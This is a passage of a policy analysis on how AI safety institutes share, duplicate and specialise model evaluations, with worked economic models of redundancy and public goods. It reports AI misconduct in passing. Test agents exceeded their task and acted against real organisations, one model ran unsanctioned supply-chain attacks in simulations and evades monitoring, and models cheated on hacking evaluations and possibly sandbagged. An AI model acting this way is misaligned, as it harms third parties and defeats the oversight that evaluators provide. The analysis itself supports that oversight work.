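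Everything in the first row helps a partner run its own tests. To rely on another institute's test, a partner needs the results and the detailed method, which are in the other two rows. The things that support redundancy are therefore the easiest for the Network to share, while those that specialisation depends on are much harder to share. Thurnherr would not want the institutes to specialise completely anyway, and warns that avoiding all duplication could create a research "monoculture".

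Company secrets are one obstacle. A developer whose secrets leaked might withhold its models from the institute and tell it less about them, and the institute might not know what to ask for. Adan and colleagues suggested in their 2024 commentary that the Network could set up secure channels, like those that financial intelligence units use to exchange information, or a central clearing house.

**National security** limits sharing even when no company objects. To find out whether a model can help with a bioweapon, testers have to develop methods for getting that help from it, which a criminal could also use. The results can be sensitive too, since they may point an attacker towards an approach that works.

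The third obstacle is **test leakage**, which lets models learn the answers. Suppose each institute that holds a secret set of questions has a 3% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is about 6% if two institutes hold the questions, and about 26% if all ten members do. An institute that wants its work checked would do better to give the questions to one partner than to everyone.

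*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), argues for selective openness and is the most detailed proposal on the subject. It says evaluators should disclose at least the purpose of a test, its method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflict of interest. A partner institute needs to know the uncertainty because, in one of the paper's examples, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a plausible true score of 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

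ISED then recommends different levels of disclosure for three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result but nothing that would help an attacker. Trusted bodies, such as governments and other evaluators, can receive more under suitable controls. Developers may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. An evaluator that can't release its questions should describe how it wrote and validated them, and perhaps add harmless invented examples. ISED also wants evaluators to keep a large share of their test questions private, because a developer could use even a partial release to generate similar training material. It considers the Network's members well suited to hold such questions.

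Thurnherr and ISED differ on how far to trust members of the Network. Thurnherr would decide case by case whether members should see detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities. ISED lists members among the bodies that could receive methods for getting round a model's safeguards, if the sender uses a secure channel. Canada has tested few models itself, so it would have more to receive than to share under such a rule. ISED's position is reasonable for countries that already exchange intelligence, such as Britain and Canada, and Thurnherr's is reasonable for countries that would have to build that trust first, such as Britain and Kenya.

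### What reliance requires

The chemical, drug and aircraft cases suggest five conditions that should hold before one institute relies on another's results. The Network does not fully meet any of them.

| Condition | Example from another field | Position of the Network in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A common method | The OECD's agreed chemical tests | Partly met: members share guidance and software, but nobody has to use them |
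| Access to records | Access Consortium reviewers can consult the company's data | Partly met: members exchanged records in joint tests, but have announced no general right to them |
| Periodic checks | On-site evaluations of laboratory inspectors | Not met |
| Known independence from the developer | Missing when the FAA delegated work to Boeing | Partly met: members are public bodies, but most depend on developers for access |
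| A right to retest | EASA's own test flights | Met for open-weight models; for closed models, only the EU has strong legal powers |

The members have made most progress on the **common method**. Their July 2026 guide is much looser than an OECD test method, which specifies how a laboratory should run a particular study. A loose guide is probably right for now, since a detailed method for testing AI agents would soon be out of date. But a partner can't assume that two results are comparable just because both testers read the same guide.

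The lack of periodic checks would be the easiest gap to close. Two visitors from other institutes could choose a recent evaluation at random and trace its main findings back to the logs, which might take a week. They would probably catch mistakes such as the one in the July 2025 joint report, which named the wrong model in its key findings. Because the field changes so fast, each institute might have a visit every year. Visitors would need the right clearance to check classified work. The joint tests have served some of the same purpose, but the members have published none since 2025.

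**Independence** is harder to judge from outside. An institute may run every test itself and still depend on the developer to supply the model, provide a version without safeguards and set the deadline. Partners need to know the terms of that arrangement, and whether the developer saw a draft and asked for changes. Governments can also exert pressure. A government that wants its country's companies to lead the world has a reason to prefer a reassuring report about their models, much as the United States had an interest in selling Boeing's aircraft.

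The right to retest matters even if institutes seldom use it, because testers have more reason to be careful if others might repeat their work. For a closed model, partners could treat the first institute's result as provisional until the developer releases the model, then buy ordinary access and repeat a sample of the tests. The model's safeguards would be on, so partners could check only some of the findings. A stronger right would have to come from the developers' agreements with the institutes, or from a law like the EU's.

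Wider efforts to share safety information have similar gaps. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, examined public information on 24 countries. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The report calls for evaluations that other countries can compare and review. China is outside the Network, so its institutes and the Network's members would need another way to exchange records.

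At present, an institute can safely rely on a partner's language tests of an open-weight model, because it can download the model, read the answers and repeat any part that looks odd. It can check much less when the model is closed. Partners who read Britain's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview could not, as far as public sources show, inspect the logs. They did have one important advantage over the authorities that validated the 737 MAX, because the British testers ran the tests themselves instead of leaving them to the developer.

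## Who does the work if everyone benefits?

Governments that read Britain's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview paid nothing for it. A published finding is what economists call a **public good**. One reader doesn't use it up for the next, and once it is online its producer can't easily keep anyone from reading it. This is convenient for readers, but it weakens each government's reason to pay for the research. (A result that an institute shows only to a few allies isn't a public good in this sense, because the institute can leave others out.)

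Suppose a new method for testing AI agents would be worth £4 million to each of two countries, A and B. The table shows what they gain after paying for it.

| Who pays | If the method costs £3 million | If the method costs £5 million |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | A gains £1 million, B gains £4 million | A loses £1 million, B gains £4 million |
| Both, half each | Each gains £2.5 million | Each gains £1.5 million |
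| Neither | No gain | No gain |

Each country would prefer the other to pay, whatever the method costs. If it costs £3 million, A would still rather pay the whole bill than go without, and so would B. One of them will probably develop the method in the end, although each may wait for the other to start. If it costs £5 million, neither will pay alone, even though the method is worth £8 million to the two of them together. They could split the bill, but each has a reason to understate how much it wants the method.

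### The best effort, the total and the weakest effort

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) that public goods differ in how people's efforts combine. Scott Barrett applied the idea to international cooperation in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Some results depend on the **single best effort**, as when one country deflects an asteroid and protects everybody. Others depend on the **sum of efforts**, as with cuts in greenhouse gases. Others depend on the **weakest effort**, as with smallpox, which remained a threat to every country until the last one had stopped its spread.

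Suppose that three institutes put in 5, 3 and 1 units of effort. An extra unit has very different effects in the three cases.

| What the result depends on | Result now | If the strongest adds 1 | If the weakest adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Sum of efforts | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Weakest effort | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When institutes try to invent an evaluation method, the result depends mostly on the best single attempt. Once someone has published a good method, a worse one adds little. Free-riding does less harm here than the word suggests, since nine institutes can borrow the tenth's method and leave no work undone. The problem arises when a method costs more than it is worth to any single government, as in the £5 million example, because no government then has enough reason to fund it alone. Nobody knows in advance whose attempt will be the best, so a few parallel attempts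 may be worth paying for at the start.

The benefit of covering many languages is closer to a sum of the benefits of each test, because a test in Kiswahili protects people who use a chatbot in Kiswahili whether or not anyone has tested Telugu. If each test costs £40,000 and is worth £10,000 to each of the Network's ten members, they gain £100,000 together, but no member will pay £40,000 to gain £10,000. Kenya might still pay for the Kiswahili test if protecting its own citizens makes the test worth £60,000 to it. The languages most likely to go untested are therefore those that no member's government has a special reason to care about, such as Hausa.

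The sum is only an approximation, though, because a criminal in London can translate a request into the language where a model's safeguards are weakest. Protection against that kind of attacker depends most on the safeguards in that language.

Keeping shared test questions secret depends heavily on the weakest effort. If ten institutes hold the same questions, and nine each have a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year while the tenth has a 20% chance, the overall chance of a leak is about 27%. Halving the risk at all nine careful institutes lowers this only to about 24%, but making the tenth as careful as the rest lowers it to about 10%. The careful institutes gain little from improving their own security, so they should consider paying to improve the tenth's, which may be weak because it lacks money or skills rather than because it is free-riding. They could also withhold the questions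 from the tenth, whereas the campaign against smallpox had to succeed in every country.

### When a second tester makes both less careful

When two testers check for the same danger, each may also be tempted to do less work and hope that the other will catch what it misses, since only one of them needs to find the danger. The earlier redundancy calculations don't include this effect, because they use the same chance of a tester missing a danger whether or not a second tester joins.

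In Ting's model, a political leader decides how many agencies should handle a task, and each agency then chooses its policy or how hard to work. Extra agencies can help a leader whose aims differ from theirs, but they help less if even one agency wants roughly what the leader wants. Several agencies can also achieve less than one, because each may leave the work to the others. By this reasoning, a government that suspects its institute of going easy on national companies has more to gain from a foreign test than one that trusts its institute. Ting also found that a leader may not need a second agency if they can take the job away from the first. The threat of losing the job works inside one government, but no member of the Network can shut down another's institute.

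The political scientist Scott Sagan gave a related warning about nuclear security in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts had urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites, and Sagan argued that this could backfire. A new guard might be working for the terrorists, each guard might relax, expecting colleagues to respond (which Sagan called **social shirking**), and managers who felt safer might take bigger risks.

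How much shirking would it take to cancel the benefit? Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that the answer depends on an assumption nobody had tested. Sagan's example begins with one guard who is 75% effective. Each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn's alternative takes off 15% of whatever effectiveness remains. If guards' failures are otherwise unrelated, the chance that at least one of them does the job is:

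| Number of guards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan's assumption | 75% | 84% | 83% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
| Bunn's alternative | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 92% | 91% |

The second guard helps under both assumptions, while the sixth is either useless or disastrous. Bunn thought his version more plausible, because many facilities employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't expect them all to stop working. But he had no data on real guards and wanted to collect some from exercises with mock attackers. AI safety institutes could run similar exercises with planted weaknesses, telling some teams that nobody else will test the model and others that two more institutes will, then comparing how many weaknesses each group finds.

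Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, worked out when extra checkers make a system less safe. In that model every checker suffers the same penalty if a fault gets past all of them, and careful checking is costly. Each checker therefore relaxes as the team grows. Let $c(q)$ be the cost of keeping one checker's chance of a miss down to $q$. Adding checkers improves safety only if:

$$\left|\frac{q\,c''(q)}{c'(q)}\right| > 1$$

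Extra checkers reduce the share of faults missed only if each further halving of a checker's chance of a miss takes more effort than the last. If every halving takes the same effort, extra checkers achieve nothing. For example, where a lone checker would miss 4% of faults, two checkers would each miss 20%, and together they would still miss 4%. If each halving takes less effort than the last, a larger team misses more.

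Hacking tests probably meet Cheng's condition, because extra certainty cost more after the first few attempts at each challenge in the July 2025 exercise. A biological test that needs a secure laboratory may fit it less well, because much of the cost comes before the first result, and further checks may be fairly cheap once the laboratory is running.

The earlier formula for two testers gives a more general rule. If a tester working alone misses a danger with probability $q_1$, and each of two testers misses it with probability $q_2$, redundancy defeats itself when:

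$$q_2^2 + r\,q_2(1-q_2) > q_1$$

Suppose a tester working alone would miss 20% of dangers. If two testers' errors are unrelated, together they do worse than the lone tester only when each misses more than about 45%. That limit drops to 31% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to about 24% if the correlation is 0.8. Two institutes that share tasks, software and an AI judge can therefore lose the whole benefit of a second test if each becomes slightly less careful. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated Sagan's guards and found that shirking by itself only wasted effort. Infiltrators reduced security, and shirking made their effect worse.

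These models also suggest a fairly easy precaution. Cheng's checkers are penalized only when all of them fail, so nobody suffers for missing a fault that a colleague caught. Two institutes could avoid this by sealing their findings, exchanging them on an agreed day and telling their governments what each had missed.

### Are any of the institutes free-riding?

A small budget is poor evidence of free-riding. Kenya's institute spends little, but it has supplied fraud tasks and judgements in Kiswahili that richer members could not easily have produced. Canada has no documented model runs in the joint tests, but its government gave C$27 million to a national AI safety research programme run by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), according to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). The programme's published findings will be freely available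 to British readers, just as British findings are to Canadians.

The American centre's lack of publications is more worrying. A member that reads the others' research but publishes none of its own benefits from the shared work without contributing to it. However, the centre may be sharing results privately, and its lack of publications could be due to the loss of its leaders rather than a wish to leave the work to others.

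Watching how members react to each other would give better evidence. If Britain spends its extra £120 million and its partners then cut back on the same kinds of test, they are probably relying on Britain. So far, governments seem to have done the opposite. Australia announced its institute two years after Britain's had started, and Japan drafted plans to test hacking skills when British results were already available for free. These governments apparently want experts of their own, which should limit free-riding on hacking tests but won't help with a language or danger that no government considers its responsibility.

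### A fund with sixteen partners

The Alignment Project, led by Britain's AI Security Institute, is the closest thing the institutes have to a shared research budget. It funds research on **alignment**, which means making AI systems act as people intend and stay under human control. The project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government invited other governments, companies and philanthropists to join. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. The list of partners below is from the project's website, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

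| Kind of partner | Partners | Sums in the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Public or publicly supported bodies | The British, Canadian and Australian institutes; CIFAR; UK Research and Innovation; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency | C$1 million from Canada |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services | £5.6 million from OpenAI; up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon |
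| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | None |

Only three of the Network's ten members contribute. Six partners joined after the launch, and Australia's institute was the only government body among them. The other seven members can read whatever the researchers publish. But without a full list of who paid what and what each government funds elsewhere, nobody can say whether a member is paying less than its share.

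The open competition drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Reviewers asked whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. Shortlisted applicants then had a few weeks to improve their plans with a sponsor from the institute, who could not sit on the panel that judged the final version. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), researchers of any nationality could apply, and grants covered all eligible costs. Poorly funded universities therefore didn't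 have to find matching money first.

These rules resemble those of a common pot, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. The Government of Canada (2025) promised C$1 million, about 2% of the eventual fund. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that the Canadian programme chose four projects, all led by Canadian researchers, and that each gets C$165,000 for a first year.

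Canada joined an international fund and spent its contribution at home, much as European agencies do in their joint calls. Other countries still benefit if the results are good, and a Canadian minister can defend the spending more easily. But this kind of fund does little for an excellent team in a country whose government hasn't joined.

OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the fund. It stated in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence the selection and would pay for additional projects that reviewers had already vetted. The average award would be at most £450,000, so the grant could cover about twelve projects. OpenAI's claim that these are additional projects is believable, since 41 shortlisted proposals still received no money. OpenAI also argued that AI companies have no comparative advantage in many kinds of research, which is a good reason to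 pay outsiders.

The arrangement is awkward because the British institute tests OpenAI's models and now leads a fund that depends heavily on OpenAI's money. The institute could reduce that worry by publishing what each partner contributed and any part that partner played in choosing projects.

Some of the research may not become a public good. The funders decide case by case whether to restrict publication, and companies may receive equity investment instead of a grant. An investor who owns part of a start-up has a reason to keep its best method private. Partners who want published research could make publication the default and require a stated reason for any exception.

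### Getting others to contribute

**Matched funding** changes the choice in the two-country example. A can offer £2.5 million towards the £5 million method if B pays the same. B then chooses between gaining £1.5 million and gaining nothing. Europe's measurement institutes have the best record with this approach. National governments have matched or exceeded the EU's money in the institutes' last two joint programmes. Some of that money would probably have gone to similar research anyway, so the totals overstate what matching achieved. A sponsor can ask for evidence that a project is new, as Britain did with its separate Challenge Fund. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes awards of up to £200,000, open to researchers worldwide, for work that wouldn't happen without the fund, but applicants have an incentive to claim this even when it isn't true.

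Under **tiered membership**, members that contribute more receive more. CERN has worked roughly this way for years. Full members pay according to national income, while associate members pay less and their companies and citizens have more limited access to contracts and jobs. CERN still publishes its physics for everyone, so the tiers affect only the private benefits of membership. The Network could do the same with staff exchanges, computing time and seats on the teams that design tests. It should count work as well as money, or Kenya would end up in the bottom tier despite providing something that the top tier needs. Access to secret test questions should instead depend on how well a member protects them, because a member that contributes a lot could still leak them.

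Published commitments are easy to make and have a mixed record. NATO's members agreed in 2014 to move towards spending 2% of national income on defence. Three of them met the target that year, and most did by 2024. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 surely did more than the pledge to raise spending, but the target made it easy to see which members were behind, and the Seoul Statement contained no such target.

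The British institute has already slipped on its promises for the Alignment Project. In February 2026 it said that applications for a second round would open that summer. By August it said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. A commitment to finish specific tests by a set date would be easier to check than a general promise to cooperate, and suit small members better than a spending target.

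Giving **credit for contributions** has some experimental support. In 1981 the psychologists Kipling Williams, Stephen Harkins and Bibb Latané published two experiments in which they asked students to cheer as loudly as they could. The students made less noise when they thought they were cheering in a group. When they believed the experimenters could measure each person's volume, the difference disappeared. Students cheering in a laboratory are very different from governments testing AI models, but the result fits Cheng's model, in which nobody can tell who did the checking.

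The Network's reports could name who wrote each set of tasks, who ran the models and who found each fault. Existing reports do this unevenly, and accounts of the same exercise have credited different members. Crediting specific work would also give institutes less reason to add their names to a report for appearance's sake.

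## What happens when a specialised institute loses access or changes course?

An institute can also stop contributing without intending to free-ride. Between June 2025 and October 2026, a new remit, a security incident and a request from the White House each interrupted work at the American or the British institute. The damage to partners depended on what they could still test and whether anyone else could do the missing work.

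### A new remit in Washington

In June 2025 the American government turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has since been renamed. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the center to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards. In July the Network published its third joint test, in which the United States did not take part.

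The change of government in January 2025 could explain both the new remit and the American absence from the third joint test. The new remit is a weaker explanation for the absence, because American involvement in the joint tests had already shrunk by February 2025, and planning for the third must have begun before the remit changed in June.

Partners lost little in this case. The other members could use open-weight models and the American version of Cybench without any American staff. The centre didn't leave the Network either. It hosted the members in San Diego that December, and in July 2026 it published a joint assessment with Britain of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, as a list of publications by AISI records. (AISI is the British institute's usual abbreviation.)

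The American centre has since moved back towards testing. Cybersecurity Dive called its new voluntary evaluations a significant reversal for an administration that had earlier dropped AI security reviews as too burdensome. The White House reconsidered after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release. A partner that had based a long-term plan on the centre's mid-2025 priorities would have had to rewrite it about a year later.

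### A pause in London

On 28 July 2026 the British institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed this on 4 August, and the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It resumed most of its testing in the week of 1 October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by then the institute had tightened the agents' internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them.

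The pause did not affect the institute's other work, and the institute found a partial substitute for the tests it had stopped. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, British testers checked whether the model would carry out attacks that nobody had asked for. They used other AI models to simulate the whole setting, so the model could not reach a real computer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it carried out such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. These simulations are good evidence of what a model will attempt, but weaker evidence of whether the attack would work, because the simulating model may get the details of a real network wrong.

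Australia and the EU had both run hacking tests in 2025, so they could have kept testing open-weight models during the pause. For closed models, the most likely substitute was the United States. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on the day of the British disclosure that the White House had just finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking skills. But the administration had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so foreign governments could not have judged the method behind an American result.

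If an institute stops a test for safety reasons, its stand-in should not take over the test immediately. The British incident was one of several across the industry, and a partner with a similar set-up might well have caused the next one. That partner would first have needed to make the same repairs, which took the British institute about two months.

### Early access, lost and regained

Britain's trouble with access began before Politico revealed, on 24 September, the White House's request to hold new models back until after an American review. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had reportedly kept from the British institute, for approved partners only. American organisations had received the model for testing, according to a Financial Times report that Kelly relayed. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

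Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. In June, the administration had imposed a broader restriction, barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) describes how cybersecurity executives, who thought the restriction might help America's adversaries, appealed against it.

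The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Narayan was "very confident" about testing the latest models but wouldn't promise that the arrangement was permanent, since Britain was relying on someone else's technology.

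Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count of 17 days runs from the first newspaper story to the second. The interruption lasted longer for Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos 5.1, which launched 40 days before the reported reversal. Other work was less affected. The GPT-6 Astra results came out on 28 September, during the dispute, although the testing may have happened before the request. British testers could presumably also buy ordinary access, with the safeguards on, to the models launched on 22 September.

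Only American testers could have stood in for Britain, and they worked for the government that had made the request. A French or Japanese institute would probably have faced the same restriction. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported a British fear that Washington would become the only reviewer of the most advanced models. In April 2024 the British and American institutes had promised to test models jointly and share access to them, but this offered little protection because neither could make commitments for the White House.

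### Why early assignments stick

A partner worried about Britain's position could build up its own testers, but it would start well behind. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, explains why such gaps tend to grow. Arthur studied technologies with **increasing returns**, which become more attractive as more people adopt them.

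The same reasoning applies to a developer choosing between two testers, X and Y. Suppose the developer would naturally prefer X by $m$ points, but every test an institute completes makes it $r$ points more attractive, because its staff get to know the developer's systems. If $n_X$ and $n_Y$ are the numbers of tests already completed, the developer switches to Y when:

$$n_Y - n_X > \frac{m}{r}$$

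With $m = 6$ and $r = 2$, a lead of four tests is enough for Y to get the next test too, which extends its lead. Y might have won those first four tests only because X was short of staff that spring.

Arthur also showed that people who always make the best immediate choice can end up with the worse technology. In this version, which uses invented figures, technology X starts out better but Y improves faster with use.

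| | Value of its 1st test | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute X | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| Institute Y | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 35 |

A planner who gives each test to whichever institute would do it better will always choose X, because X improves with each test and Y never gets its first. Yet if Y had done the tests from the start, its total would have matched X's after three tests and passed it after four. Once X has done ten tests, its next one is worth 20 and Y's first is still worth 8, so Y would need 13 tests to make up for the switch. Each further test X completes raises that number by one, so the best time to try Y is at the beginning.

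In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David described how typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. He called this process **path-dependent**, meaning that its outcome depended on the order of earlier events. It had three causes: typists' skills had to match the machines, a common layout became cheaper as more people used it, and retraining was expensive.

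All three causes have counterparts among AI safety institutes. Staff who know Inspect, the British testing software, are most useful where tests run in Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes already use it, and the software becomes more valuable as more people write tests for it. Relations with companies also take a lot of work to build, because each new tester needs secure connections, legal agreements and the trust of a developer's engineers.

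However, an arrangement can last because it is good. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for a better keyboard than QWERTY was weak, so the world may have lost little by keeping it. Britain's lead also has causes besides an early start, including a budget far larger than the American centre's. A partner that wants to challenge the division needs some evidence, which Arthur's theory can't provide, that another institute could do better after a fair amount of practice.

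### Can an annotator become a tester?

Members that mainly translate prompts and judge answers have the most to lose from an early division of work. An institute that judges Kiswahili answers, for example, gets better at that but gets no practice in running a model or repairing a broken test environment, so a planner looking only at the next exercise will ask it to judge answers again.

In the joint tests, South Korea moved from judging answers to running models within five months, while Canada and Kenya still have no documented model runs. Three exercises are too few to show that any country is stuck, but that risk will increase if the Network keeps using the same leaders.

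Judging is also an insecure speciality. It is valuable now because automated judges make many mistakes in some languages. If they improve, the leaders will need fewer people to check them, and an institute that has done nothing but judging will have little to offer. Such an institute also couldn't take over if Singapore or Britain had to stop.

A remedy requiring few resources would be for each of these members to repeat one finished test a year from start to finish on an open-weight model, with an engineer from the original team available to help. The first attempt would probably be slow and contain mistakes. In the table above, the equivalent drawback is the difference between 8 and 20 on Y's first test. This is worth accepting if Y might learn quickly, but wasteful if Y has no staff to keep the skill afterwards.

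### What is a standby worth?

A **standby** is a team that can take over when the specialist is unavailable. Let $p$ be the chance that the specialist is unavailable when a dangerous model appears, $d$ the chance that the standby would then detect the danger, $H$ the expected harm in a year that timely detection would prevent, and $C$ the standby's yearly cost. Its net value is:

$$V = p \times d \times H - C$$

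The standby is worth having if $H$ is greater than $C/(p \times d)$.

The British interruptions give a rough figure for $p$. From 4 August to 11 October 2026, the institute had either paused its riskiest hacking tests or lost early access to new American models, and for a week both were true. That is 68 days, or 19% of a year. Averaged over the period since November 2023, it is about 6%. (One bad summer is a poor basis for a forecast, and the institute could still do a good deal of other work.)

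Suppose a standby costs £2 million a year and would detect 60% of dangers. Both figures are guesses. In the third row, the standby is outside the United States and loses access when Britain does, so it can help only in the 51 days before the dispute became public.

| Case | Share of the year in which it could help | Chance of detection | Yearly harm at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions as frequent as in 2026 | 19% | 0.6 | £18 million |
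| Interruptions at the average rate since 2023 | 6% | 0.6 | £56 million |
| As in 2026, but the standby loses access too | 14% | 0.6 | £24 million |
| As in 2026, but the standby is out of practice | 19% | 0.3 | £35 million |

A 1% yearly chance of a £5 billion attack that an early warning would prevent is an expected loss of £50 million a year. That would justify the standby in every row except the second. But the harm is much harder to estimate than the rest of the formula, and easy to set too high. Some dangers can wait until the specialist returns, and the developer's own testers may find others. If these account for half of the £50 million, the standby pays for itself only in the first and third rows.

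A standby is worth more if it also runs tests when the specialist is available. If the specialist misses 20% of dangers and the standby's errors are unrelated, the standby would catch a further 12% in normal times. With interruptions as frequent as in 2026, this lowers the break-even harm from £18 million to about £9.5 million, provided the same budget covers the extra tests.

### Skills that go stale

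The best objection to a standby is that it will be out of practice when it is needed, partly because test material ages quickly. In late 2026 the British institute built Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test so far. It simulated a company network that had passed a security review and contained no deliberate weakness. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in within five hours, although the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". A standby using tests from 2025 might find that every new model passes them all, and would then be unable to tell from the results which model is more dangerous.

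The staff's judgement also becomes outdated. In July 2026 the British institute reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. It also found that letting agents use more computing power changed how capable they appeared. A team that last ran a serious test a year earlier might miss the cheating, or set the old limit on computing power and declare a dangerous model harmless. This false reassurance could be worse than having no standby, because a government that knows it has no test may be cautious.

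The standby could run regular drills. Twice a year, it could run the specialist's latest test on a model already on sale, without seeing the specialist's result, and then compare the two. If drills keep the chance of detection at 0.6 instead of 0.3, they are worth about £0.9 million a year even at the lower rate of interruptions, assuming £50 million of preventable harm. They would also provide some independent checks. A government should probably pay for a standby only if it will also pay for the drills.

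### Which safeguards would have helped?

A standby is one of several ways to reduce dependence. The table compares five safeguards by how much each would have helped partners in the three events.

| Safeguard | American change of remit | British pause | American hold on new models | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small second team | Yes | Yes, once it had made the same repairs | Only with separate access | Yearly cost; skills fade |
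| Rotating leads | Yes | Partly | No | Less experienced leaders |
| Dated assignments | Yes, at the next review | No | No | Reviews favour the current holder |
| Legal rights of access | No | No | Perhaps | Needs legislation; may conflict with American orders |
| Shared tools and records | Yes | Partly | Only for models partners can obtain | Shared faults; leaks |

A backup team should rely on different people for access than the specialist institute does. A British specialist with an Australian backup would be a weak pairing for American models, because one decision in Washington could cut off both. Australia would still be a sensible backup for open-weight models. It has experience repeating other institutes' tests, and in May 2026 its new institute agreed with Britain to collaborate on evaluation practices and share findings.

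Rotating which institute leads each test would give more institutes experience while the stakes are low. The Network could have Japan lead the next language test and Australia the next hacking test, with Singapore and Britain as advisers. Rotation makes less sense for pre-release tests, because a developer may give a new leader less time or a more restricted version of the model.

Under **dated assignments**, an institute would hold a speciality for perhaps two years and then have to justify keeping it. The holder will nearly always look better at the review because it has had all the practice. Reviewers should therefore compare what each institute could achieve over the whole next term, after some training, as in the example of X and Y. An end date also makes it less embarrassing for an institute to lose the work.

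**Legal rights of access** are the only safeguard that directly addresses a developer's refusal to give access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that giving the British institute such a right would take legislation. Goodwill again proved limited on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland wrote to a committee of British MPs. White (2026) praised the company's work with the institute but declined to give the committee the full version of an outside report on Anthropic's research, while accepting that the redactions made the report hard for others to verify.

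A British law would not have settled the September dispute by itself. If British law required access and the American government forbade it, a company might have delayed or cancelled its model's British launch. The EU's powers would probably have helped little with Mythos 5.1, since the AI Act covers models that companies supply in Europe and Anthropic offered this one only to American organisations. A legal right to access is more useful when a company is reluctant to grant it but free to do so. Even then, a company that now volunteers extra help might start providing only what the law requires.

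**Shared tools and records** are the cheapest of the five, and the institutes have made the most progress here. In June 2026 Britain released parts of the software behind its evaluations, in addition to Inspect, and has since published a free tool for following what an agent did during a test. A standby institute still needs the tests themselves, including those too sensitive to publish. After every major evaluation, the specialist could deposit the latest version of its tests with one trusted partner, along with the settings, logs and notes on known faults. If the specialist then stopped work, the partner could start with up-to-date tests, though it would still need permission to run them on an unreleased model.

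## Should interpretability research be divided or run in parallel?

A standby team can take over a hacking test because the method for running it already exists, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to tell from a model's internal workings whether it is lying. The problem is becoming more urgent. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is better at avoiding monitoring.

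Suppose an institute suspects that a model failed a chemistry test on purpose. It could look inside the model in at least three ways:

- A **probe** is a small program that learns to recognise one pattern in the model's internal numbers, such as a pattern that appears when the model writes something false.
- A **sparse autoencoder** breaks those numbers into a very large number of separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then try to work out what each feature means.
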